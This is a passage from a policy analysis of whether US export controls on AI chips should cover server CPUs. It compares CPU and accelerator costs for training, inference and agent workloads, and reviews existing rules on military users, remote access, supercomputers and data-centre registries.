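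Buyers could avoid the rule by splitting an order of 2,000 into three orders from different distributors, much as exporters in the 1990s avoided objections by shipping computers rated just under the limit. To prevent this, BIS could count everything a buyer and its affiliates purchase in a year, but then distributors would have to report even small sales of the covered models. Buyers could also choose slower CPUs. Intel's 60-core Xeon 8490H, with a TPP of about 1,870, would fall outside the rule, and around 2,240 of them match the peak speed of 1,000 of the 128-core model.

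Customers' loss of trust would shrink least. A customer in Germany or India who hears that Intel's CPUs report their location to a US system may not care that only 5% of models do so. A rule that relied on sales records alone would avoid this problem, because it would add nothing to the chip. Beijing could still object to the licence requirement and retaliate against the rest of the $20 billion that Intel and AMD earn in China.

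## Whether untracked CPUs could replace accelerators

Extending controls to CPUs would be worthwhile only if someone who couldn't get accelerators could use CPUs instead. At today's speeds and prices, the hardware for training a large model on CPUs would cost roughly four to six times as much as the accelerators for the same run. The gap is smaller than CSET estimated in 2020, but anyone with access to accelerators, even smuggled ones, would probably still prefer them. CPUs are better suited to running finished models than to training them, and AI agents need large numbers of CPUs for work that accelerators do badly or not at all.

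### The chips compared

The table compares Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P with three generations of Nvidia accelerators and the LX2, a Chinese CPU with matrix engines and high-bandwidth memory. The speeds are theoretical peaks and exclude speedups from skipping zeros.

| | Xeon 6980P | LX2 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | CPU | CPU | accelerator | accelerator | accelerator |
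| First available | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 262 | 241 | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 845 | 4,000 | 3,350 | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s each way) | 384 | about 100 | 450 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Power (watts) | 500 | 690 | 700 | 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Price | $6,079–$17,800 | not public | about $25,000 | about $40,000 | not public |

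The Xeon's speed is given at its base clock, and would rise to 419 trillion if every core could hold 3.2 GHz. Its link figure counts all the lanes for attaching other devices, and an owner would have to fill them with network cards to reach that figure. The LX2's link figure is its share of the server's network connection. The Rubin figures are preliminary, and its power figure is an outside estimate.

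Nvidia doesn't publish prices, so the prices used here for its chips are approximate. Intel launched the Xeon at $17,800, according to Overclock3D's *Intel sets record pricing with their new flagship Xeon 6980P CPU*, but the retailer Newegg has listed it for $6,079. At Newegg's price, a dollar buys about 43 billion operations per second on the Xeon and 40 billion on the H100. The loophole therefore looks real on peak speed per dollar of chip, though it looks much less attractive for training.

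### A training run of 10^26 operations

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), so a run of that size is a reasonable test. Suppose a developer wants to finish it in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Then:

Chips needed = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain over the whole run. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to about 16,000 H100s. At 40%:

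H100s needed = 10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500

Published figures for training on CPUs are scarce. The most useful one comes from LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with about 45,000 LX2s and no accelerators. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, describe using 40,960 of its CPUs to train a 6.3-billion-weight model that compresses satellite images. They sustained 15.7% of peak speed. If a cluster of Xeons did equally well:

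Xeons needed = 10^26 ÷ (262 × 10^12 × 0.157 × 7,776,000) ≈ 312,500

The next table estimates the chips' power draw and cost. Including each chip's share of the server, memory and network, it assumes 1.25 kilowatts and $40,000 for an H100, 1.8 kilowatts and $60,000 for a B200, and 0.7 kilowatts and $15,000 for a Xeon. The figures exclude cooling and buildings.

| Chip | Utilisation | Chips | Megawatts | Hardware cost |
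|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 40% | 14,300 | 26 | $0.9 billion |
| H100 | 40% | 32,500 | 41 | $1.3 billion |
| H100 | 23% | 56,500 | 71 | $2.3 billion |
| Xeon | 40% | 123,000 | 86 | $1.8 billion |
| Xeon | 22% | 223,000 | 156 | $3.3 billion |
| Xeon | 15.7% | 312,500 | 219 | $4.7 billion |
| Xeon | 2% | 2.5 million | 1,700 | $37 billion |

The 22% row uses the highest speed that Zhang and colleagues recorded on LineShine, which they did not sustain. The 40% row is a ceiling, based on a report by Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helped found the TOP500 list of supercomputers. He reports that LineShine's software can exceed 40% of the matrix engines' capacity, but this figure is for individual operations, not a whole training run (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). The 2% row comes from an earlier project on 16,384 CPUs in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which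 Zhang and colleagues include in a list of large training runs. Those CPUs have no matrix engines, and the model had only 7 million weights, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to how a modern Xeon would perform.

The same list includes a run in which 6,144 H100s trained a 60-billion-weight language model at 23% utilisation, sustaining 1,423 quadrillion operations per second. LineShine's 40,960 CPUs sustained 1,543 quadrillion, 8% more. Each H100 therefore did the work of about six of LineShine's CPUs, although its peak speed is only four times as high. The ratio is approximate because the two models were quite different.

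The full LineShine system draws about 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so the CPUs in that run would account for roughly 38 megawatts. At 1.25 kilowatts each, the H100s would draw under 8 megawatts. This fivefold difference in power is close to the difference in the table, which gives some reason to trust the table's assumptions.

The Xeons would cost more than the H100s even at a much lower chip price. To match the H100s' total of $1.3 billion, each Xeon would have to cost about $4,200 installed, which is less than Newegg charges for the chip alone. If all the cores could hold 3.2 GHz without losing utilisation, the developer would need about 195,000 Xeons. These would cost $2.9 billion, still over twice as much as the H100s. Electricity would add little to either total. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 90 days of power would cost about $38 million for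 the Xeons and $7 million for the H100s.

Supply would be a bigger obstacle. If Intel sells about 575,000 Xeons a year with a TPP of at least 2,400, as the last section supposed, the 312,500 needed for one training run would be more than half of a year's sales. These chips are already scarce, and the buyer would have to compete with cloud companies for them. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Chinese cloud and internet companies being pushed into long-term supply commitments.

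A developer could wait longer instead. LineShine could in principle finish a 10^26 run by itself, but it would take just over two years at the speed Zhang and colleagues sustained. By then, other developers would have moved on to newer models.

A well-funded company or a government laboratory could do smaller runs on CPUs. A run of 10^24 operations, slightly more than Meta needed for its largest Llama 2 model in 2023, would take about 3,100 Xeons, 2.2 megawatts and $47 million. The same run would take 325 H100s and $13 million, so a rule meant to stop runs this small would also have to track very small groups of accelerators.

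### Why CPUs fall so far below their peak

Slow memory is the usual explanation, but it accounts for less of the difference between these two chips than one might expect. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations. With 16-bit numbers the chip has to read two matrices and write one, 6 million bytes in all, so it does about 333 operations for each byte it moves. To keep its matrix engines busy, the Xeon needs:

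262 trillion operations per second ÷ 845 billion bytes per second ≈ 310 operations per byte

The H100 needs about 295 operations per byte. Both chips can just about run at full speed on matrices of this size, but they have to wait for memory on smaller ones unless the data is already in cache. The Xeon has a quarter of the H100's speed and a quarter of its memory bandwidth, so the ratio between the two is about the same on both chips. The Xeon compares worse with newer accelerators such as Rubin, which has about 15 times its speed but 26 times its memory bandwidth.

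The LX2 needs only about 60 operations per byte from its fast memory, yet it sustained only 15.7% of its peak. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons. Each group of 38 cores has only 4 gigabytes of fast memory, so most of the model has to stay in slower memory. A group reads from its own fast memory at 450 gigabytes per second, but at only 45 from the memory of the other CPU in the server. Most AI training software also targets GPUs, where each step does so much arithmetic that the time spent launching it hardly matters. On a CPU, launching steps takes a noticeable share of the run.

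Getting data into a matrix engine takes work too. According to *HiNa-MoE* (2026), AMX reaches its peak only if software first rearranges one of the two matrices into a special layout. *CUTEv2* (2026) found that existing CPU matrix engines reach only moderate utilisation on BERT, an older language model that uses many small matrices. The larger matrices in Llama 3 suited the paper's own design better, but ordinary vector operations then took about as long as the matrix work, and a faster matrix engine alone would not speed them up.

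Links between machines become the main difficulty as the cluster grows. Suppose the 10^26 run trains a model with 500 billion weights, and each step uses 16 million tokens (words or word fragments). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a step needs 4.8 × 10^19 operations. A cluster fast enough to finish the run in 90 days would complete each step's operations in 3.7 seconds. At the end of the step, the copies of the model have to combine their proposed weight changes. A server holding a whole copy would have to send about 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit network connection.

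Developers therefore split each copy of the model across many chips, so that each chip sends only a small part of the changes. But the chips sharing a copy must then exchange intermediate results at every layer. Eight H100s in a server can exchange data at 450 gigabytes per second each way. A Xeon can exchange data quickly with the other CPU in its server, but it reaches everything else through the network, at 50 gigabytes per second over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. An owner can add network cards, as LineShine's designers in effect did by giving each server 1,600 gigabits per second. That raises the cost per CPU, and there are about ten times as many chips to connect as in the H100 cluster.

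For these reasons, 15.7% may be optimistic for 312,500 Xeons. LineShine has faster memory than a Xeon and a network designed for the purpose, and Zhang and colleagues used fewer than a seventh as many CPUs. But LineShine was new, and engineers can improve the software that caused some of its problems. Dongarra reports that one new routine made attention, a central operation in language models, almost 14 times as fast as the best earlier version.

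CPUs can at least train models of a useful size. Besides the satellite-image model, researchers have used LineShine to train billion-parameter models of the forces between atoms, as described in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026).

### Running finished models

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this goes. In the second, called decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed when there is only one user.

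Many recent models suit CPUs better than older models did because they use a mixture of experts, which means they contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token, so it needs a lot of memory and fairly little arithmetic. An ordinary server can hold a terabyte of memory, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

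KTransformers, a program from researchers at Tsinghua University and their collaborators, takes advantage of this by keeping the experts in the CPUs' memory and putting the parts that every token uses on a GPU. In early 2025 the developers tested a compressed 4-bit version of R1 on a server with two 32-core Xeons and one gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. They compared KTransformers with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on CPUs.

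| Software | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 | 4.5 |
| KTransformers, before its AMX version | 74 | 11 |
| KTransformers, with AMX | 255 | 11 |

AMX more than tripled the speed of reading the prompt but made no difference to the speed of writing the answer, which agrees with Chrapek and colleagues' tests on very small batches. Arm's matrix engine has the same limitation. *SMEPilot* (2026) reports that writing the answer made poor use of the engine, and that such steps could run slower on it than on the ordinary CPU cores.

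Eleven tokens per second is faster than most people read, so one researcher or a small office could use R1 this way, but a commercial service would need far more. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, produced about 14,800 tokens per second on average while serving many users at once. In a day, that server would produce about 1.3 billion tokens and the KTransformers server about one million. Batching requests would narrow the difference a lot.

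A test on LineShine suggests how fast a CPU can run an AI model. Mujtaba's *China's LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs* gives a speed of 578 tokens per second for each LX2 on a DeepSeek model, but doesn't state which model or how many requests ran at once. The figure can't be for a single request to a model like R1, because the chip would have to read 37 gigabytes of 8-bit weights for each token, and at 4,000 gigabytes per second that limits it to 108 tokens per second. The figure is plausible for a large batch. R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token, so an LX2 working at 15.7% of its peak would produce around 510 tokens per second.

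If the test used a model of that kind, each H800, at 1,850 tokens per second, matched only about three LX2s, compared with about six per H100 in training. The comparison is shaky, because the workloads may differ and the LX2 has nearly five times the memory bandwidth of the Xeon. But it fits with what limits each job, since running a model needs far less communication across the whole cluster than training does when separate groups of machines can answer separate users.

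Many companies also own the CPUs already. A typical Xeon with AMX might have 32 cores at 2.2 GHz, for a peak of about 72 trillion operations per second. If Chinese buyers get 2.8 million of these a year, the midpoint of the earlier estimate, the chips' combined peak would equal that of about 200,000 H100s. Adjusting for lower utilisation on CPUs reduces that to around 80,000. Most of these chips are busy with other work in thousands of separate places, so nobody could turn them into one training cluster. A cloud company could still use its idle CPUs at night to summarise documents or label data, at little more than the cost of electricity.

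CPUs and GPUs can also share the work. *CoX-MoE* divides a mixture-of-experts model between a Xeon CPU with AMX and a workstation GPU, the RTX 6000 Ada. The GPU's peak speed, about 364 trillion operations per second, is only two and a half times the CPU's. Sharing the work this way gets more out of a limited supply of accelerators, which may be more useful to a smuggler's customer than replacing them.

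### CPUs for agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as those for running code, searching the web or querying a database. The model runs mostly on accelerators and the tools mostly on CPUs. Developers train agents by letting them attempt huge numbers of practice tasks. For a programming task, each attempt needs its own copy of the software and a CPU to compile the code and run the tests.

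*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that CPU tool processing took up to 88% of the total time in agent workloads that relied heavily on tools. If a task took 100 seconds and tools accounted for 88 of them, an accelerator ten times as fast would shorten it only to about 89 seconds, whereas CPUs twice as fast would shorten it to 56. But 88% is the extreme case, and the time spent on tools doesn't directly determine how many CPUs are needed, since a CPU waiting for a web page can work on something else.

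Chip sales already reflect the demand. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, links the surge to a rising number of CPUs per GPU in large data centres. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, also names agents as a big driver of the demand Intel has been unable to meet.

None of this work needs a matrix engine. A developer could use AMD's 128-core EPYC 9754, which doesn't have one. It listed at $11,900 when the 128-core Xeon cost $17,800, according to TechRadar's *Intel's 128-core wonder processor is also its most expensive CPU right now*. A TPP limit would not cover that chip, and a licence that switched off AMX would leave an agent's tools running at nearly full speed. To restrict CPUs for agents, a government would have to restrict ordinary servers, as the United States tried to do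 and mostly gave up on in the 1990s. Such a restriction might hurt an AI developer, but only one that also had accelerators to run the model.

### What the alternatives cost

Someone who can't legally buy advanced accelerators has several options besides CPUs. The table gives a price for each one, based on the same 90-day run of 10^26 operations. Most of the prices are assumed round numbers, because smuggled chips have no published prices and rental rates vary. The table doesn't account for whether the buyer could find enough chips, or whether buying or renting them would be legal.

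| Option | Utilisation | Chips | Assumed price per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented H100s | 40% | 32,500 | $2.50 an hour | $0.2 billion |
| Gaming GPUs (RTX 4090) | 15.7% | 496,000 | $3,000 installed | $1.5 billion |
| Huawei Ascend 910C accelerators | 30% | 55,000 | $35,000 installed | $1.9 billion |
| Diverted H100s at double the chip price | 40% | 32,500 | $65,000 installed | $2.1 billion |
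| Xeon 6980P CPUs | 15.7% | 312,500 | $15,000 installed | $4.7 billion |

Renting H100s is by far the cheapest option because the developer pays for only 90 days, though a developer who bought hardware would still own it afterwards. Renting CPUs doesn't offer the same saving. Large cloud companies charge around 5 cents an hour for each processor thread, including memory, so all 256 threads of the Xeon would cost about $13 an hour, five times the assumed hourly price of an H100. At that rate, the run would cost over $8 billion before discounts.

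The figure for gaming GPUs is the least reliable. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and slow links to other cards, so it might not reach the utilisation assumed here. At 5% utilisation, the developer would need 1.6 million cards, which would cost about as much as the Xeons. The Huawei figure is also uncertain, and China's limited capacity to make advanced chips may matter more than their price.

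CPUs would be the better buy only if diverted H100s sold for more than about $129,000 each, roughly five times the normal price. At that price, the accelerators for the run would cost $4.7 billion, as much as the CPUs. Smugglers could also supply enough chips, since the run would need only about 5% of the computing power they brought into China in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

### What would make CPUs matter

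CPUs would become more attractive if their speed grew faster than that of accelerators. Growth rates depend on which products one compares. Intel's fastest Xeon went from 117 trillion 16-bit operations per second in January 2023 to 262 trillion in September 2024, growing about 1.6-fold a year. CPUs built for supercomputers have improved at a similar rate over a longer period. According to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), Fugaku has 158,976 of Fujitsu's A64FX chips and a 16-bit peak of 2.1 quintillion operations per second, or about 13 trillion per chip. The LX2, which came six years later, is 18 times as fast, which also works out to 1.6-fold growth a year.

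Nvidia's accelerators went from 312 trillion operations per second with the A100 in 2020 to 4,000 trillion with Rubin in 2026, which is growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year, or 1.4 if measured from the H100 in 2022. So CPUs have been improving slightly faster, but comparing chips of about the same age gives less reason to expect CPUs to catch up.

| Period | CPU | Accelerator | Accelerator's speed advantage |
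|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A64FX (13 trillion) | A100 (312 trillion) | 24 times |
| Early 2023 | Xeon 8490H (117 trillion) | H100 (989 trillion) | 8.5 times |
| Late 2024 | Xeon 6980P (262 trillion) | B200 (2,250 trillion) | 8.6 times |
| 2026 | LX2 (241 trillion) | Rubin (4,000 trillion) | 17 times |

Accelerators' advantage over CPUs shrank when CPUs gained matrix engines, but there is no sign of a steady decline since. If CPUs kept improving by 1.6 times a year and accelerators by 1.4 to 1.5, CPUs would need between 15 and 35 years to close the late-2024 gap. The table also understates accelerators' advantage, because they gain more than CPUs from the shorter number formats that developers increasingly use. TOP500 compares supercomputers on 64-bit arithmetic and on a second test that allows lower precision. LineShine was 3.6 times as fast on the second test as on the first, while El Capitan,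 a US machine with AMD accelerators, was 9.2 times as fast.

The performance of AI clusters is growing faster than that of either CPUs or accelerators. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025. Even with CPUs improving by a factor of 1.6 each year, a CPU cluster would need over 50% more chips every year to keep pace.

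A sudden jump in CPU performance, like the one AMX brought, seems more likely than steady growth to let CPUs replace accelerators. If a new matrix engine made the 128-core Xeon four times as fast at the same price and utilisation, a CPU cluster would cost slightly less than one of H100s. *Is x86 ready to ACE it?* (Lam and Nockert, 2026) describes ACE, a specification for a successor to AMX from an industry group that includes Intel and AMD. No chip had ACE as of July, and its effect will depend on how much chip area designers give it. If AMD adopts it, many more server CPUs will have matrix engines.

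Better software could cut the cost of the Xeon run nearly as much as a new engine could. At 40% utilisation, the run would cost $1.8 billion, less than the diverted H100s in the table. Nobody has shown that a large training run on CPUs can reach 40%, but LineShine gives many skilled engineers a reason to try.

CPUs would also matter if governments made accelerators much harder to get. For training, governments would have to close off smuggling, remote rental, gaming GPUs and Chinese accelerators together, since all of these are cheaper than using CPUs. A developer who lost only one or two of them would most likely move to the next cheapest. For running models, CPUs would matter under much looser controls, because a company short of accelerators can move some of that work to CPUs it already owns.

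If all the cheaper routes did close, US controls on Xeons might still not be enough. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine was still the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2026. The machine uses a custom Chinese processor, the LX2, and its designers started work on the hardware in 2023. They haven't disclosed who manufactures the LX2 or by what process, so it is hard to tell how many more China could make. But a registry of Intel's and AMD's chips would not include the LX2, which has the best published record of any CPU for training large models.

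## Controls on sites, users and total capacity

A government can restrict CPUs without knowing where each one is. It can refuse sales to certain buyers, limit how much computing power a customer may rent, or make the owners of large sites register and accept inspections. The United States already restricts CPUs by buyer. Its new rule on rented computing power does not cover CPUs, and proposals for registering sites and clusters differ on whether to include them.

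### Military buyers, listed buyers and supercomputers

One US export rule applies to microprocessors by name. A seller needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that a processor will go to a military user or a military use in China, Russia or certain other countries. The rule covers processors that handle numbers of at least 32 bits and perform at least 5 billion floating-point operations per second. A single core of Intel's 128-core Xeon is more than ten times as fast as this threshold, so practically every CPU in a modern server, PC or phone is covered. The bills in Congress use the rule's term for these chips, "microprocessor microcircuits", to exclude CPUs.

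The definition of a military user covers armed forces, police, intelligence agencies and any organisation whose work supports military uses. In December 2020 BIS published a first list of 58 Chinese and 45 Russian organisations it considered military users, but sellers must also watch for military users who aren't on the list. A Chinese AI company with no known military customers can still buy any number of Xeons.

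The Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. For most of them, the licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, including the slowest CPU. In 2015 BIS listed four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which cut them off from Intel's Xeons. It added Huawei in 2019 but let Intel keep selling the company laptop CPUs under licence until May 2024. Huawei now sells laptops with its own processors. A listing can stop direct sales to a large, well-known buyer, but it also gives that buyer a strong reason to find a substitute.

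A third rule depends on what the buyer is building. In 2022 BIS began requiring licences for chips that the seller knows will go into a supercomputer in China, and it revised the controls in October 2023. The 2022 rule covered chips under several control numbers, including 5A992, where Intel has listed its Xeons, so CPUs count. Under the rule, a supercomputer is a system that can theoretically perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the space taken up by 400 large racks.

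At its base clock, the 128-core Xeon can perform about 8.2 trillion 64-bit operations per second, all of them with its vector units. The threshold is therefore:

Xeons needed = 100 quadrillion ÷ 8.2 trillion ≈ 12,200

About 1,500 H100s would reach the same threshold. Because 12,200 Xeons would match roughly 1,300 H100s in training, the rule is about equally strict on both chips, although BIS didn't write it with CPU training in mind.

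The volume limit makes it less certain that the rule covers CPU clusters. Including their share of server and network power, 12,200 Xeons draw about 8.5 megawatts, or 21 kilowatts per rack across 400 racks. Supercomputers often reach that density, but many ordinary server halls run at under 10 kilowatts per rack. A cluster built at ordinary density might never fit 100 quadrillion operations per second into the specified volume, however large it grew. BIS could fix this by dropping the volume limit, but the definition would then cover many commercial cloud regions.

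All three rules depend on what the seller knows. BIS can supply that knowledge by telling a company in writing that a product or buyer poses a military risk, which immediately creates a licence requirement. It did this with Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022, weeks before it published the rules that became 3A090. It could do the same for a CPU without waiting for Congress.

### Ordinary chips in Russian weapons

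Russia provides the best evidence on how such controls work for commodity chips. In February 2022 the United States began requiring licences for most semiconductors going there, and Intel and AMD stopped selling to the country. That summer the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Most of the components came from US companies.

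Some of those parts were years old, so a chip in the wreckage of a missile doesn't prove that anyone broke the new rules. Customs records are better evidence. Reuters and the institute found that at least $2.6 billion of computer and other electronic components entered Russia in the seven months to October 31, 2022. At least $777 million of these were made by five Western chip makers whose products had turned up in Russian weapons, including Intel and AMD. The goods arrived through traders in places like Hong Kong and Turkey. The Kyiv School of Economics later estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods important to its weapons production were only about 10% below their pre-sanctions level.

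This evidence applies to CPUs only with some caution, because many of the Intel and AMD parts in the weapons were programmable logic chips from Altera and Xilinx, companies that Intel and AMD had bought. A missile also needs only a few chips, whereas a training cluster needs thousands of one recent model. Smuggling on that scale is possible. At the lowest price quoted earlier for the 128-core Xeon, $777 million would buy about 128,000 of them. But Russia's imports were many different products from many small sellers, and a buyer seeking 128,000 copies of Intel's scarcest CPU would attract much more attention.

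The restrictions on Russia were also easier to enforce than a rule about military users would be in China. A customs officer who finds a Xeon on its way to Moscow has reason to stop it without knowing who ordered it. In China, Intel can lawfully sell the same chip to a distributor, which can sell it to anyone. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons institute, on the Entity List since 1997, had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020, largely through resellers. If such a well-known buyer could get CPUs, a little-known company buying for one on the Entity List should find it fairly easy, at least in small quantities.

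### Rented computing power

Controls on buyers miss customers who use chips remotely. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent accelerators abroad that it could not have imported.

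The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap by regulating the hardware in the data centre. BIS says the rule aims to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments. A seller needs a licence if it knows that covered products will go into a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

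The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts to supply that much computing power to such a company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Sites that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster says that linked data centres count together if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

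The threshold corresponds to these numbers of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 4,194 ≈ 2,860 128-core Xeons

In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. The 2,860 Xeons could complete about 9 × 10^23 in the same period at the utilisation recorded on LineShine. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would require about 43 times as many H100s, so the threshold is well below the scale of frontier training.

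But the remote-access rule doesn't cover the Xeons, because it applies only to products under 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), 4A090 and the related .z entries. A data centre in Malaysia could rent 100,000 Xeons to a company in Beijing, and as long as BIS treats those CPUs as outside 3A090, none of the hardware would need a licence under this rule. The supercomputer rule wouldn't apply either, because the machine would be in Malaysia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) notes that the remote-access rule defines its products by classification and names no chip maker. If BIS classified a CPU under 3A090, the rule would cover it automatically.

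The rule is a little less clear about sites with both kinds of chip. Suppose a Chinese customer rents 500 H100s and 1,000 Xeons in one data centre. The H100s amount to 7.9 million TPP and the Xeons to 4.2 million, so the total passes the 12 million threshold only if the CPUs count. In the introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one place to a significant volume of computing power and in another to significant volumes of advanced semiconductors. The narrower reading, which excludes CPUs, is more likely because everything else in the rule concerns controlled chips, but an operator near the threshold would want BIS to confirm it.

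The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers them a lesser security threat. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the computing power only for recommender systems, and the exemption comes with reporting requirements. The same chips can train a recommender or a language model, so BIS will have to rely on those reports or find a way to check what a customer runs. Extending the rule to CPUs would create the same problem on a much larger scale.

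Customer checks are a lighter way to control access to rented CPUs. When BIS loosened its policy on chips like the H200 in January 2026, it required Chinese recipients to screen their own customers and block remote access by barred parties (Federal Register, 2026). That condition applies only to chips exported under a licence, so it doesn't cover CPUs that don't need one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained large AI models with dangerous uses. The proposal defined its scope by the service, so it would have included customers who rented only CPUs. The department hadn't finalised it when the administration changed a year later.

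### Registering sites and clusters

A register of data centres could cover CPUs without anyone having to decide whether a CPU is an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe one for verifying a treaty. Operators would register any site above a certain size, including sites that have no AI chips but could be repurposed. Their example threshold is 1 megawatt of power, enough for about 1,000 H100s.

A trigger based on power is stricter on CPUs than on accelerators, because CPUs use more electricity for the same amount of training. One megawatt can power about 1,400 of the 128-core Xeons, including their share of the server and network, and these would do about as much training as 150 H100s. The registry would therefore cover a CPU cluster long before the cluster could match the training capacity of a 1-megawatt accelerator cluster.

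The drawback is that many ordinary sites would have to register. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimates that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, of which 335 to 1,325 are larger than 10 megawatts. From these figures, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that between about 1,325 and 30,000 are larger than 1 megawatt. It adds that the count of large sites is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese ones. At BIS's 2025 rate of 1,840 checks a year, inspectors could visit every known site above 10 megawatts in under a year, but visiting 30,000 sites would take 16 years.

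Owners could also fail to register. An electricity company would notice a 10-megawatt load, but the load might belong to a cryptocurrency mine. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores use around 1 megawatt, and an outside observer could not identify a data centre of that size from its power use. Monitoring also needs the electricity companies' cooperation, which a government hiding a cluster would not allow.

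Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to monitor some registered sites more closely than others. They would first exclude sites whose chips can't support a large training run, which under the current export definitions covers most CPUs. A hall full of Xeons would therefore appear in the registry but be excluded at the next step. However, they say the definition of AI computing power should stay flexible. They also warn that site registration would expose sensitive places, such as data centres that run a government's classified networks, to inspectors who have no interest in their contents. Most of these places presumably run on CPUs.

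Other proposals register clusters by computing power, and whether they cover CPUs depends on their wording. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which lapsed in January 2025, owners had to report any cluster that was in one data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order didn't specify a type of chip, so a CPU cluster could qualify. Reaching that capacity would have taken about 380,000 of the 128-core Xeons at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed.

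*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets a far lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Its rules are written for AI chips, and it calls on countries to avoid housing these with other chips, except supporting ones. That suggests an ordinary CPU cluster would not count, though negotiators could decide to treat CPUs with matrix engines as AI chips. If they did, 60 of the fastest Xeons, or about 220 of the more typical 32-core model, would be enough to require registration. Many universities and hospital groups own that many servers. A threshold this low is workable only because few organisations outside the AI industry own 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in mid-2025.

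*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that training spread over many small sites weakens cluster thresholds. It recommends chip registries, limits on both computing power and memory for unregistered clusters, whistleblower programmes and inspections. The memory limit would apply to memory attached to accelerators and wouldn't transfer easily to CPUs, because one well-equipped server can hold as much ordinary memory as 16 H100s have high-bandwidth memory.

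### A CPU cluster the size of an ordinary data centre

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Completing a run of that size in 90 days on CPUs would take about 31,000 of the 128-core Xeons, drawing 22 megawatts before cooling. A typical new data centre has a capacity of about 20 megawatts, according to *Compute at Scale*, so this cluster would look much like any other from the outside.

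| Mechanism | Do CPUs count? | Would it catch this cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Military-user rules | yes | only if the seller knows or suspects military use |
| Entity List | yes | only if the seller knows that a listed organisation is involved |
| Supercomputer rule | yes | yes, if the cluster is in China, the seller knows its purpose and the servers are close together |
| Remote-access rule | no, while CPUs are outside 3A090 | no |
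| Cluster reporting, 2023 order | yes | no, at most 16% of the threshold |
| Draft treaty, 16 H100-equivalents | probably not | only with a wider definition of AI chips |
| Site registry, 1 megawatt | yes | yes, unless the owner hides the site |

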